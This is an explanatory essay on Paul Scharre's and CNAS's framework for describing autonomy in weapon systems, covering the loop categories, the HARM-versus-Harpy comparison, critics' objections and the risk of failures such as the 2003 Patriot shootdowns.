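# Paul Scharre and CNAS on automatic, automated and autonomous weapons

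## Three things "autonomous" can mean

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that chooses and attacks targets on its own after a person launches it or switches it on. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since May 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, but they began without a common vocabulary. Torpedoes have steered themselves towards ships since the Second World War, and some air defences have had automatic firing modes for decades, so most modern arsenals already contain some autonomy. Two people who both object to "autonomous weapons" may have different machines in mind. Between 2015 and 2018 the American defence analyst Paul Scharre, partly with the political scientist Michael Horowitz, developed a way to describe how much autonomy a machine has and what kind.

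Scharre served in Iraq and Afghanistan as a US Army Ranger and then worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. According to his CNAS biography, he led the working group there that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems. A profile in TIME and a review of *Army of None* by the Air Force officer Nathaniel Lewis in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* confirm this. In 2013 Scharre left for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, where he is now executive vice president. Horowitz taught at the University of Pennsylvania and was an adjunct fellow at CNAS when the two wrote together; he later served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense. Both men have worked inside the department whose weapons they classify, and this shows in their method of starting from weapons already in service.

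Scharre and Horowitz (2015) wrote *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, published that February, to settle what the words mean before anyone argued about law or ethics. They noted that some campaigners were calling for a ban before anybody had agreed on what it would cover. A year later, in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) took up a narrower problem for defence professionals. He assumed that an autonomous weapon could do its job lawfully in at least some situations, and asked how much worse its failures might be than those of a weapon that waits for a person's approval. His book *Army of None* (2018) is for general readers and covers the technology, the movement to ban it, and the legal and ethical disputes. In a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, Scharre said the book's guiding question was what happens when a Predator drone has as much autonomy as a self-driving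 car.

### Why there are no levels

Scharre and Horowitz write that autonomy, in its simplest form, is a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Anti-lock brakes, air bags and the system that takes over a military aircraft when a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground all meet this definition. So does a thermostat. C4ISRNET's *Five questions on autonomous weapons and the future of war* (2018), an interview with Scharre about the book, opens with the remark that a thermostat, properly considered, is an autonomous system. Because the definition covers so many machines, calling one "autonomous" conveys little, and people usually want to know how much autonomy it has.

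Writers usually describe how autonomous a machine is with a scale of numbered levels. Scharre and Horowitz abandoned such scales because different writers' levels rarely match, and they noted that the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had rejected the idea in 2012. A deeper problem is that a scale has to measure a single quantity, and "autonomous" can refer to several. A self-driving car whose driver sits ready at the wheel is far more complicated than an old mechanical thermostat in an empty house, but the thermostat runs with nobody able to step in. Neither machine is plainly the more autonomous one, and adding more levels to the scale would not change that.

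Scharre and Horowitz replaced the ladder with three independent dimensions: which task the machine does, how the person relates to the machine while it does the task, and how complex the machine is. They think much of the confusion arises because people switch between these dimensions without noticing.

### The task

In their view, it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous or semi-autonomous without naming the task. An "autonomous car" is autonomous at driving, but a person still picks the destination and perhaps the route. The tasks in an attack include finding possible targets, tracking and identifying them, aiming, choosing which ones to attack and in what order, timing the shot, steering the missile and setting off the warhead. A machine might do nearly all of these while a person still chooses the targets.

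Two months after the paper, Scharre emphasized this point more strongly in a speech to CCW delegates, published by CNAS as *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). He called the task "undoubtedly the most important" dimension and proposed asking, for each task, whether a person does it, the machine does it under supervision, or the machine does it and nobody can intervene. This clarifies the original scheme by defining the person's role for each task rather than for the whole machine. A drone, for example, can be fully autonomous at flying while a person controls every shot.

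### In, on and out of the loop

The answers to that question have well-known names, which come from picturing a decision as a loop that may or may not include a person.

With a **human in the loop**, the machine does something, then waits for a person's approval before continuing. This is also called semi-autonomous operation. Scharre adds in a footnote to the 2016 report that the person must have enough information to judge what the machine is doing, so approving every request unread does not count.

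With a **human on the loop**, or supervised autonomous operation, the machine does not wait. A person watches and can stop it.

With a **human out of the loop**, the machine acts and no person can intervene while it does. This is what "fully autonomous" means on this dimension, though the phrase is easily misread as describing how intelligent the machine is. The 2016 report gives the example of a household thermostat running while the owner is away, when the owner can't find out whether it worked until they come home.

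The categories describe a relationship between a person and a machine, so the same device can move from one to another. Scharre notes that if the thermostat is connected to the web, and the owner checks it from a phone and can change the setting, it is supervised while the owner is looking. When the owner puts the phone away, the human is out of the loop again, though the thermostat has not changed. A specification sheet therefore may not be enough to determine a weapon's category. One also has to know about the communications link and how the crew uses the weapon.

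Others use these terms less carefully than Scharre does. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), written after a White House memorandum ordered a review of Directive 3000.09, complains that people use labels for human control interchangeably, though some concern technical capacity and others concern policy.

### From automatic to autonomous

The remaining question is how complex the machine is, which people describe with the words "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous". Thermostats show the difference. An old mechanical thermostat is automatic because it has one fixed response. It turns on the heating when the room cools below a set point. A programmable thermostat is automated because it follows rules, such as a timetable the owner has typed in. The Nest "learning thermostat" works out its own timetable from the owner's behaviour,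 so someone who read the code beforehand could not say when the heating would come on next Tuesday. Some people reserve the word "autonomous" for this sort of machine.

The three thermostats differ only in complexity. They do the same job, and in an empty house they all do it with the human out of the loop.

The wording changed somewhat between the 2015 paper and the 2016 report:

| Word | Scharre and Horowitz, 2015 | Scharre, 2016 | Examples |
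|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Very simple, mechanical response to the surroundings | Simple reflex at a threshold, easy to predict | Toaster, mine, mechanical thermostat |
| Automated | More complex, follows rules | The same | Self-driving car, programmable thermostat |
| Autonomous | Self-direction, self-learning, or behaviour that the code does not directly reveal | Learning, adaptation or evolutionary behaviour; for some people, complex rule-following in pursuit of a goal | Robot that teaches itself to move, learning thermostat |
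| Intelligent | No definition, but a place at the far end of the spectrum | Human-level performance, at least on narrow problems | Chess computer Deep Blue, quiz computer Watson |

Both texts describe how people use these words rather than defining them, saying that people "often" use a word one way or "sometimes" reserve it for another. Both also say that the categories have no clear boundaries and that people may disagree about what to call a given system. Scharre repeated this to the CCW delegates, noting that people differ on how much complexity makes an automated machine autonomous. That distinction matters most to the delegates.

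The self-driving car shows that the scale is imprecise. Both texts call it automated, which puts it below the learning thermostat, though a car that can cross a city is surely the more complex machine. The scale seems to combine several properties: how complicated a machine is, whether it learns, how far an outsider can predict it, and (with Deep Blue) how well it performs. These often increase together, but not always. The car's place on the scale also depends on how engineers build it. Scharre distinguishes neural networks, which learn from large sets of data, from systems that calculate by rules, and a car that recognises pedestrians with a neural network does not work by rules alone.

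The meaning of "autonomous" drifted a little from machines that learn towards machines that pursue goals. "Self-direction" already appeared next to learning in 2015. In 2016 the main entry is about learning and adaptation, and Scharre reports the pursuit of goals as a rival usage without adopting it. Under that usage, the self-driving car would count as autonomous because it has a destination and works out for itself when to stop and turn.

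The emphasis shifts again with *Army of None*. The book still distinguishes the three words, and Lewis credits it with making the distinctions clear through examples from Scharre's time as a Ranger. The Cove, an Australian Army site, summarises a podcast in which Scharre starts from the same three words and the blurred lines between them. But when he discussed the book in 2018, learning played little part in what he meant by autonomy. At the Carnegie Council, his benchmark for a highly autonomous machine was the self-driving car, which the earlier texts had called only "automated". He described cars gaining autonomy one feature at a time, through self-parking and lane keeping. He gave the same account in a later interview with 80,000 Hours, where the end point was a car with no steering wheel. He spoke to C4ISRNET of a weapon's "freedom (aka autonomy)", by which he meant how long it may search,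 over how large an area, and for how wide a set of targets.

Freedom in this sense is best understood as how much the person has delegated to the weapon within a given task. It is different from complexity, since a crude weapon can have a great deal of freedom. A land mine that stays armed for years, for example, has more freedom in time than almost any missile. Freedom is also not quite the same as being out of the loop, because two weapons may both be beyond recall while one has minutes to act and the other has hours.

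Horowitz has moved the same way. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, he and Lauren Kahn call autonomy a spectrum and say that the right question about a weapon is how autonomous it is. This is only a partial return to the single scale that he and Scharre rejected in 2015, because the new spectrum measures how much discretion a weapon has in one task, selecting and engaging targets, and does not measure the machine's intelligence.

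### The toaster and the mine

Scharre and Horowitz compare a toaster with a mine. Both are automatic, because each works by a very simple mechanical switch, and both run with the human out of the loop once someone has set them going. The answers to two of the three questions are therefore the same for both devices. They differ only in their task, which is browning bread for the toaster and killing people for the mine.

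The example shows that a machine's danger can't be judged from its sophistication, or from its loop category alone. It also completes the argument that task, complexity and the person's role are independent. The toaster and the mine differ only in task, the three thermostats differ only in complexity, and when the person stops watching the web thermostat, only the person's role changes. Because each can change while the others stay the same, none can serve as a measure of the others.

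In practice, the three affect each other. Harder tasks in messier surroundings need more sophisticated machines, as Scharre grants in the 2016 report, and operators find it harder to foresee when such machines will fail. The three are independent in the sense that the answer to one question never logically gives the answer to another.

*Between a Roomba and a Terminator* (Scharre 2015), a companion article to the joint paper, also concludes that "full autonomy" is a meaningless term. This is compatible with Scharre's use of "fully autonomous" for a human out of the loop, because a machine can be fully autonomous at one task without being fully autonomous in general. No machine performs every military task, and people still choose the mission and set its limits. Scharre proposed asking instead whether a machine has enough autonomy to do a particular job. In his 2015 judgment, large surveillance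 drones such as the Global Hawk already had enough autonomy for their job, since they flew themselves while people made decisions about the mission. Ground vehicles could follow a leader in a convoy but could not yet cross cluttered terrain with their communications cut.

For weapons, the disputed task is deciding to attack a particular target. Scharre told the CCW delegates that a machine does not need much intelligence to take over that decision from a person. The spectrum from automatic to autonomous is therefore the wrong basis for distinguishing one kind of weapon from another.

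## Deciding whether a weapon is autonomous

Scharre and Horowitz draw the line between weapons at a single human decision, the choice of specific targets. Their 2015 paper defines three kinds of weapon ("engage" is the military word for attack):

- An **autonomous weapon system** is one that, once activated, is "intended to select and engage targets" that no human has specifically decided to attack.
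- A **human-supervised autonomous weapon system** does the same, but operators can monitor it and halt it if necessary.
- A **semi-autonomous weapon** automates one or more targeting functions, but is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has decided on.

A "weapon system" here includes the missile, the launcher, the sensors, any communications links and the whole targeting process, so the person who picks the target is part of it. Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) repeated the three definitions that April in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, a primer for CCW delegates.

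A weapon is semi-autonomous if a person has decided which specific target or group of targets it will attack, however sophisticated the weapon is. If no person has decided this, the weapon is supervised if someone can watch it and stop it, and fully autonomous otherwise. These are the same loop categories, applied only to the task of choosing targets.

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on whether a human decides on its particular targets. *Autonomous Weapons and Human Control* (Scharre and Sayler, 2016) describes an autonomous weapon as one that humans program and launch, but that can then pick its own targets over a wide area. Scharre and Horowitz used the word "decision" only of people, because asking whether a machine decides leads into arguments about intelligence and free will. They suggested "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" as clearer names for the two main classes, though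 Scharre kept the older terms in his book.

### Homing weapons

The German Zaunkönig ("Wren") torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. By then the crew could no longer control it. Scharre and Horowitz still class it as semi-autonomous, because the U-boat crew found a specific ship before firing at it, and the homing device only corrected the aim. Firing a Wren into empty ocean in the hope that a ship would turn up would have wasted the torpedo.

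According to *Army of None*, two U-boats sank in the winter of 1943–44 when their own torpedoes circled back towards the sound of their propellers, and Germany then set a safety distance of 400 metres before homing could begin. Nobody had decided to attack those submarines, but the accidents do not change the torpedo's classification, because the definition concerns what the weapon is meant to hit.

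Some later guided weapons, such as GPS-guided bombs, fly to a set of coordinates and do not select a target. Others, like the Wren, home on a target's heat, noise or radar signature, and these "lock on" either before or after launch. A missile that locks on before launch leaves with its seeker (its own sensor) already tracking the target that a person chose. One that locks on after launch has not yet detected its target when it leaves and must find it on the way.

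A weapon can count as semi-autonomous even when much of the attack is automatic, as with an air-to-air missile fired beyond visual range. The pilot never sees the enemy aircraft, even as an image. A computer reports a possible target, usually from radar, and the pilot considers that report along with the aircraft's height and speed, its response to electronic identification signals, and the general situation. If the pilot fires in lock-on-after-launch mode, the missile carries no data about that particular aircraft. It flies to a point in space, turns on its seeker and searches for anything that fits its parameters. The pilot therefore has to time and direct the shot so that only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's view when it turns on. *Army of None* reports that American pilots call this kind of launch going "maddog" because the missile will go after the first target it detects.

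The missile thus remains semi-autonomous partly because of its short reach and partly because of the procedure the pilot follows. Its ability to tell one aircraft from another may contribute very little.

The pilot also cannot recall the weapon. Scharre and Horowitz do not think this makes it autonomous, since nobody could recall a slingstone or an arrow either. Recall depends on whether the weapon has a communications link. Newer Tomahawk cruise missiles have one, so their operators can redirect them in flight. Without the link, the operators could not change their minds after launch, but the missile would still be flying to a target that a person had chosen.

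Choosing a weapon's target is a limited kind of control. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* (2026), Horowitz describes a pilot who fires a radar-hunting missile at what the pilot believes is a legitimate target. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and the radar might be on the roof of a school or a hospital. Horowitz still classes the weapon as semi-autonomous. The label means that somebody chose the target, even if they chose badly.

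### HARM and Harpy

Two weapons that hunt the same prey make the clearest comparison. The American High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) and the Israeli Harpy both detect the emissions of enemy radars and fly into them. Scharre and Horowitz set out their performance in a footnote, and dividing range by top speed gives roughly how long each can stay in the air:

| | HARM | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
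| Maximum range | 90 km | 500 km |
| Top speed | Over 1,200 km/h | 185 km/h |
| Range divided by speed | 0.075 hours, or about 4.5 minutes | About 2.7 hours |
| What the person launching it must know | Where a specific radar is | That radars are probably somewhere in the area |
| Class | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a single-use weapon that flies a search pattern until it finds a target of the right type. It travels less than six times as far as the HARM but stays up about 36 times as long. If a radar switches on an hour after launch, a Harpy may still be overhead to attack it, but a HARM launched at the same time would have come down 55 minutes earlier.

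In a July 2014 article for Just Security, Scharre wrote that the HARM and the Harpy might detect radars in the same way, though the Harpy's seeker probably has a wider field of view. He said the key difference was how people intend to use the weapon and what the operator has decided at launch. A HARM crew must know of a particular radar, because otherwise the missile will almost certainly run out of fuel and fall, whereas a Harpy crew need only believe that enemy radars are in the area.

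Loitering alone does not make a weapon autonomous. *Army of None* classes loitering munitions as semi-autonomous when a person approves each target. The Harop, a later Israeli version of the Harpy, has a communications link that lets an operator direct it onto a target. In 2015 the Harpy was the only loitering munition Scharre and Horowitz could find in service anywhere, and it attacked without a person approving each target.

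### Cases near the line

The American **sensor fuzed weapon** attacks columns of tanks. An aircraft drops a canister that releases ten submunitions, and each submunition throws out four spinning discs called skeets. Each skeet searches the ground with laser and infrared sensors and fires a slug of metal into any vehicle it detects. No person matches skeets to vehicles, so one could argue that the skeets choose their targets. Scharre and Horowitz call the weapon semi-autonomous because the pilot has chosen the group of vehicles and the skeets have only seconds to search. *Army of None* compares it to a salvo of forty homing missiles fired at one tight cluster, but also says that it "defies categorization". CNAS (2021) wrote that in two-stage munitions of this general kind, each submunition "selects and engages a specific target in the group without human intervention". This is close to the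 usual description of an autonomous weapon, and the whole system falls outside that class only because the pilot chooses the group.

Mines fit the definitions less well. Under a literal reading of the two questions, a land mine is fully autonomous, since nobody decides who will step on it and nobody can stop it when someone does. Scharre and Horowitz set mines aside, arguing that they are simple and therefore predictable, that they don't move, and that whoever lays them knows where they are, or at least which area they are in. The argument from simplicity fits poorly with their scheme, which treats complexity as separate from the choice of targets. Immobility is the better reason, because the person who lays a mine chooses where it can explode, even without choosing who will be hurt.

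That reasoning does not apply to an **encapsulated torpedo mine**, which sits moored to the seabed until a passing ship sets it off, then releases a torpedo that chases the ship. The American CAPTOR, now retired, had a published range of 8,000 yards, a little over seven kilometres, whereas a ship has to pass more or less over an ordinary mine. Scharre and Horowitz therefore group these weapons with loitering munitions. They named the Harpy and the PMK-2, a torpedo mine that Russia and China had in service, as isolated examples of existing fully autonomous weapons.

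Supervised weapons are much more common. By Scharre and Horowitz's count, at least 30 countries in 2015 had or were developing defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each shot. They include Patriot air defence batteries, the Aegis system and Phalanx guns on warships, and devices that protect armoured vehicles from rockets. The crew sets the criteria for a threat beforehand, such as its speed and direction. Many of these systems can also wait for approval, so a crew can switch the same gun from semi-autonomous to supervised operation by changing its mode. Scharre and Horowitz stress that armies and navies have used the automatic modes narrowly, to protect bases and vehicles with people in them, against objects rather than people, and with a crew close enough to disable the machine by hand. One possible exception is a South Korean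 sentry gun that targets people, but reports conflict on whether it can fire without a person's approval.

Human supervisors may be too late to prevent a weapon's first mistake. Scharre noted in 2014 that operators may learn of a malfunction only when the system attacks something it should not have. In the law review article *The Killer Robots Are Here* (2015), Rebecca Crootof adds that the CNAS definition requires only that operators be able to monitor the weapon, so it would still count as "supervised" if nobody was watching.

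Crootof also doubts that every weapon classed as semi-autonomous belongs in that class. Israel's Iron Dome needs an operator's approval before it fires, which makes it semi-autonomous on the 2015 definitions, but the operator has only seconds to respond. She thinks such approval can become a formality. On her account, a weapon is autonomous unless the person has time to assess the target, its military importance and the likely harm to others. Scharre set a similar condition in 2016, that approval be informed.

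### Whether a homing missile selects its target

The argument over homing missiles began before the 2015 definitions and helped shape them. Scharre and Horowitz (2014), in *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, asked whether homing torpedoes, which nearly every modern military uses, were "killer robots". Mark Gubrud (2015), a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, debated the question with them and then published his objections in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

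Gubrud starts from what the missile does in flight. If the target is beyond its seeker's range at launch, the missile must later detect an object and classify it as the target. Its computer calculates how well the signal matches stored patterns, and the missile attacks if the score passes a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold high, but if they required certainty, the missile would never attack. Gubrud calls this a decision by the machine. The operator had a particular ship in mind, but the missile can only aim at a sensor image, which may not be of that ship.

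He would therefore call any weapon autonomous once it operates without further human intervention. Hitting the target its user wanted shows only that it has not malfunctioned yet. He also thinks the CNAS wording is far too permissive. If a person need only nominate the target, he writes, even the Terminator might count as semi-autonomous. His real-world example is the American Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which the Pentagon classed as semi-autonomous. Lockheed Martin's promotional video showed the missile steering round unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet and picking out one ship from those around it, all without human contact.

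Crootof's objection is narrower. The Pentagon's 2012 directive treats missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous because human procedures limit what they will encounter, but she points out that autonomous weapons will operate within human limits too. She credits the CNAS definitions with making the human decision clearer, and her own test is similar. Under hers, a semi-autonomous weapon pursues a particular target that a person has selected, while an autonomous one can pursue anything with certain characteristics. She compares this to a Roomba robot vacuum, whose owner can either set it on one dirty spot or leave it to clean the room. The British Brimstone missile searches for vehicles that match a stored radar signature. She wrote that it was autonomous if operators gave it a general type of target rather than a specific one, but she could not tell which they did.

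She also rejects Gubrud's definition because it groups together weapons with very different amounts of human involvement. Her view of a missile fired at a known aircraft is therefore closer to Scharre and Horowitz's than to Gubrud's, although their paper cites both critics in the same footnote.

In that footnote, Scharre and Horowitz reply that having a seeker does not mean that a weapon selects its targets. If it did, autonomous weapons would have existed for nearly three-quarters of a century and "this entire discussion is a lot of fuss for nothing". They see a significant difference between a munition sent after a target that a person chose and one that searches a wide area to find a target itself. They added the human decision to the definition to make this difference clear.

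The remark about fuss is the weaker part of the reply. It rests on a premise from the start of their paper, that autonomous weapons, however one defines them, generally do not exist yet, so a definition that includes large numbers of existing weapons is "almost certainly wrong". That is a sensible way to find out what worries people about future weapons, but it can't show that a homing missile does not select targets. Gubrud accepts that his definition includes existing weapons. He answers that the fuss is about the future, and that a treaty could list the older kinds of weapon it exempts. The authors' own definition also includes some existing weapons, the supervised defences of some 30 countries, which they describe as a notable exception.

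The difference between a chosen target and a wide search is more persuasive, and the HARM and the Harpy support it. But it makes a weapon's classification depend on how people use it as well as on its hardware. Scharre accepted this in 2014 when he wrote that a sensor fuzed weapon dropped blindly, with no known vehicles below, "would be selecting its own targets". The same must be true of a HARM fired on a hunch. Scharre and Horowitz would answer that nobody sensible wastes a missile like that, which is probably right as a rule but is a claim about military habits. The word "intended" also leaves unclear whether the designer's intention counts or that of the crew using the weapon. Crootof avoids the problem by asking what a weapon is *capable* of, but this means calling a Phalanx autonomous even if its crew approves every shot.

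"Specific group" is also hard to apply because the definitions set no limit on the number of targets or the area. A column of tanks in one field is clearly a specific group, while "enemy radars in this region" is clearly not. An armoured brigade scattered through a forest is harder to classify, because a commander might know the unit well without knowing where most of its vehicles are. The definitions also set no limit on how long a weapon may search before the person's choice of target stops counting. The HARM's four and a half minutes and the Harpy's 2.7 hours fall clearly on opposite sides, but the status of a weapon that searched for half an hour might not be clear.

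Scharre's account of the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile shows why it can be hard to decide whether a weapon is autonomous. The US Navy had this missile from 1982 to 1994, and *Army of None* calls it the first operational fully autonomous weapon because it could search a wide area and attack a ship that it found. But Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who had trained on it, told Scharre that it could fly further than the launching ship could see, so a helicopter or patrol aircraft had to find an enemy ship first. The search pattern helped to make up for any distance the enemy ship had moved since then. Used like that, the missile was going after a specific ship that a person had chosen, which should make it semi-autonomous. Scharre calls it autonomous because it was free to search, and he writes that "freedom, not intelligence" defines an autonomous weapon. In his Carnegie Council talk on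 *Army of None*, however, he presented the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile as a weapon whose target a person chooses. Classifying a weapon by who chooses the target usually gives the same result as classifying it by its freedom to search, but the results can differ for a long-range missile hunting a ship that has moved.

Lawyers have not settled what selecting a target involves. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) points out that NATO doctrine treats it as a series of steps that narrow a pool of candidates, and argues that definitions should consider how the operator and the weapon divide those steps. A HARM pilot chooses one radar and leaves the missile to find it, while someone launching a Harpy specifies only "enemy radars in this area" and leaves the weapon to select among them. Gubrud is right that the machine takes the last step in both cases, but Scharre and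 Horowitz are also right that the HARM pilot has done far more of the choosing.

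## Judging what a failure could cost

A weapon's seeker can misidentify what it has found, no matter who chose the target. In his 2016 report, Scharre compares the harm such a mistake could cause in an autonomous weapon and in a semi-autonomous one that does the same job.

Scharre defines a failure as anything the machine does that its operator did not intend, whether the cause is a bug, an enemy hacker or the operator's own mistake. The risk depends on the probability of a failure and its consequences. People can lower the probability by foreseeing where the machine will go wrong and not using it there, and can limit the consequences by stepping in once it has gone wrong.

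### Damage potential

Damage potential is the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it. It depends on how hazardous the task is in its setting and on the time between failure and correction. A self-driving car, for example, can do more harm in a crowded street than on a closed track. For weapons, Scharre adds the speed of attack, the amount of ammunition and the distance the weapon can travel. A bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has a far higher damage potential than a quadcopter with a pistol, even if both are fully autonomous.

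The potential damage also depends on how many weapons are in use. Identical weapons run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them, and Scharre wants militaries to add up the damage that all weapons of a type operating at the same time could do. A human gunner may fire on his own side, but thousands of gunners are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. The risk of simultaneous failure remains even if the machine errs less often than a person would.

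A weapon's loop category mainly affects how soon someone can limit the damage from a failure. An operator can stop a semi-autonomous weapon after any shot, but a fully autonomous one carries on until it finishes its task or runs out of ammunition. A supervised weapon falls in between, though supervision can be worthless when events move too fast for the operator to intervene. Scharre calls the steering wheel of a self-driving car in dense highway traffic "merely the illusion of control" if the driver is not paying attention.

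A machine's complexity, which ranges from automatic to autonomous, mainly affects how well people can foresee its failures. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at those lower rates, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Some errors show up only in unusual conditions. Eight F-22 fighters lost their onboard computers when they crossed the International Date Line on their first Pacific deployment. Everyone knew about the line, but no test had covered crossing it. Neural networks also make stranger errors. In one experiment he cites, image classifiers were more than 99.6% confident that patterns resembling static were animals or other objects. Scharre concludes that complex machines may behave well and predictably under most conditions, but their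 operators can't be sure which conditions will make them fail.

### One fault in four weapons

Scharre applies this to four weapons that hunt radars. Two are the short-lived HARM and the loitering Harpy. The other two are hypothetical drones that search as widely as a Harpy but carry several missiles and return afterwards. Only one of the drones needs a remote operator to approve each target. Suppose all four weapons have the same faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

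A faulty HARM can hit only what comes into its narrow view during its short flight, and the operator can then stop firing HARMs. A Harpy can also hit only one thing, but it has far more time to encounter something friendly, and its operators may be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air. The semi-autonomous drone releases only one missile per approval, so it could do about as much damage as a HARM despite its long range. The fully autonomous drone could keep attacking the wrong things until it ran out of missiles.

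As an invented example, suppose a force uses ten of each weapon, each with its own crew, and each drone carries six missiles. The table gives the largest number of friendly radars that each group could destroy.

| Weapon | If all crews hear of the first mistake before firing again | If each crew has to discover the fault itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ten HARMs, fired one after another | 1 | 10 |
| Ten Harpies, all in the air | 10 | 10 |
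| Ten semi-autonomous drones | 1 | 10 |
| Ten fully autonomous drones | 60 | 60 |

For the semi-autonomous weapons, the total depends on how quickly crews learn of a failure from one another. Scharre's comparison does not show this because it follows a single operator. The maximum figures also leave out how likely each weapon is to encounter a friendly radar. If a friendly radar came into view of one HARM in fifty but one Harpy in two (again, invented figures), ten HARMs would hit 0.2 friendly radars on average and ten Harpies would hit five.

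Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, because it cannot return. A reusable drone, however, can patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. If it is fully autonomous, it could attack an enemy radar and start a war that nobody had ordered, even if its seeker identified the radar correctly.

Scharre concludes that autonomous weapons inherently have a higher damage potential. This is true only when they are compared with equivalent semi-autonomous weapons. A large cruise missile that a person sends to the wrong building can kill far more people than a small autonomous weapon that malfunctions.

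### The Patriot shootdowns

Scharre's main military example is the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq and killed three aircrew.

A British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time (Scharre gives the date as 24 March). According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), its flight path fitted the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile like the HARM. The criteria were broad because they covered such missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic "friend or foe" query, most likely because its equipment had lost power without the aircrew knowing. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and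 trust the system, and they fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The second loss, on 2 April, had a different cause. After the Tornado, commanders put the launchers on standby to give people a second look before anything fired, but they left the batteries in automatic mode. Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes what followed in *Patriot Wars*. Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only that they prepare, but in automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire. The interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18 Hornet. Scharre suggests only that it may have found the Hornet while searching for the nonexistent missile, because Army investigators had not explained why it hit the aircraft.

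These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the campaign, or 18%. The other nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005) judged eight of those successful and the ninth probably so. However, the failure rate was tiny relative to the opportunities for error. There were about 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 coalition flights, and the board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. If every battery had seen every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million sightings and an error rate of roughly one in a million.

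Both figures are correct, and they differ so much because enemy missiles were rare, with more than 4,000 friendly flights for each one. Software that mistook one flight in 4,500 for a missile would have produced about as many false targets as real ones. The board noted that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks, which the crews in Iraq did not face. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where an approaching object was much less likely to be a friendly aircraft.

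### Normal accidents

Scharre explains the shootdowns with a theory from Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents*. It applies to systems that are both complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. In such systems, accidents may be rare but are inevitable over a long enough period. Designers can't reliably calculate the accident rate in advance because they don't know all the ways the system can fail.

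Complexity makes failures harder to foresee and slower to correct. The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leaky seal led two cooling pumps to shut down. Someone had left a valve in the backup system closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Another valve stuck open. The failures unfolded within 13 seconds, but the operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that this last valve was stuck.

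On this theory, a person who approves each shot loosens the coupling, because one bad engagement no longer leads directly to another. Scharre compares the person to the circuit breakers that stop share trading when prices fall too fast. Accidents are more likely in war because no regulator can suspend a battle and the enemy is trying to cause them by hacking or sending false signals.

Anything with a constant chance above zero will happen eventually, so "inevitable over a long enough period" is a weaker claim than it sounds. It is more useful to estimate how many errors to expect in one war. That number is *n* × *p*, where *n* is the number of encounters and *p* is the chance of an error in each. Scharre imagines telling policymakers that a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting friendly forces, which sounds safe but would produce 100 errors on average over a million encounters.

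If each encounter has a probability *p* of 1 in 10,000 of producing an error, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in *n* encounters is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, or 63% after 10,000 encounters. Linked errors would still average 100 per million encounters, but their timing would differ. Independent errors would be scattered through the campaign, giving people time to react, while a shared software flaw could cause many at once.

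Showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without an error, in conditions that resemble the actual war. Organisations can also misjudge their own risks. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, and its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle fewer than 100 missions later.

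Some organisations run dangerous machines safely. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. By 2003, it had not lost any submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubts that many countries could maintain that standard across all their autonomous weapons.

### What the person is there for

Scharre distinguishes three roles that people now play in an attack:

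- As **essential operator**, the person does something without which the weapon would not work properly, such as steering it.
- As **moral agent**, the person judges whether the attack is justified, for instance whether a target is worth the likely harm to civilians.
- As **fail-safe**, the person can stop or change the attack if the weapon malfunctions or the situation changes.

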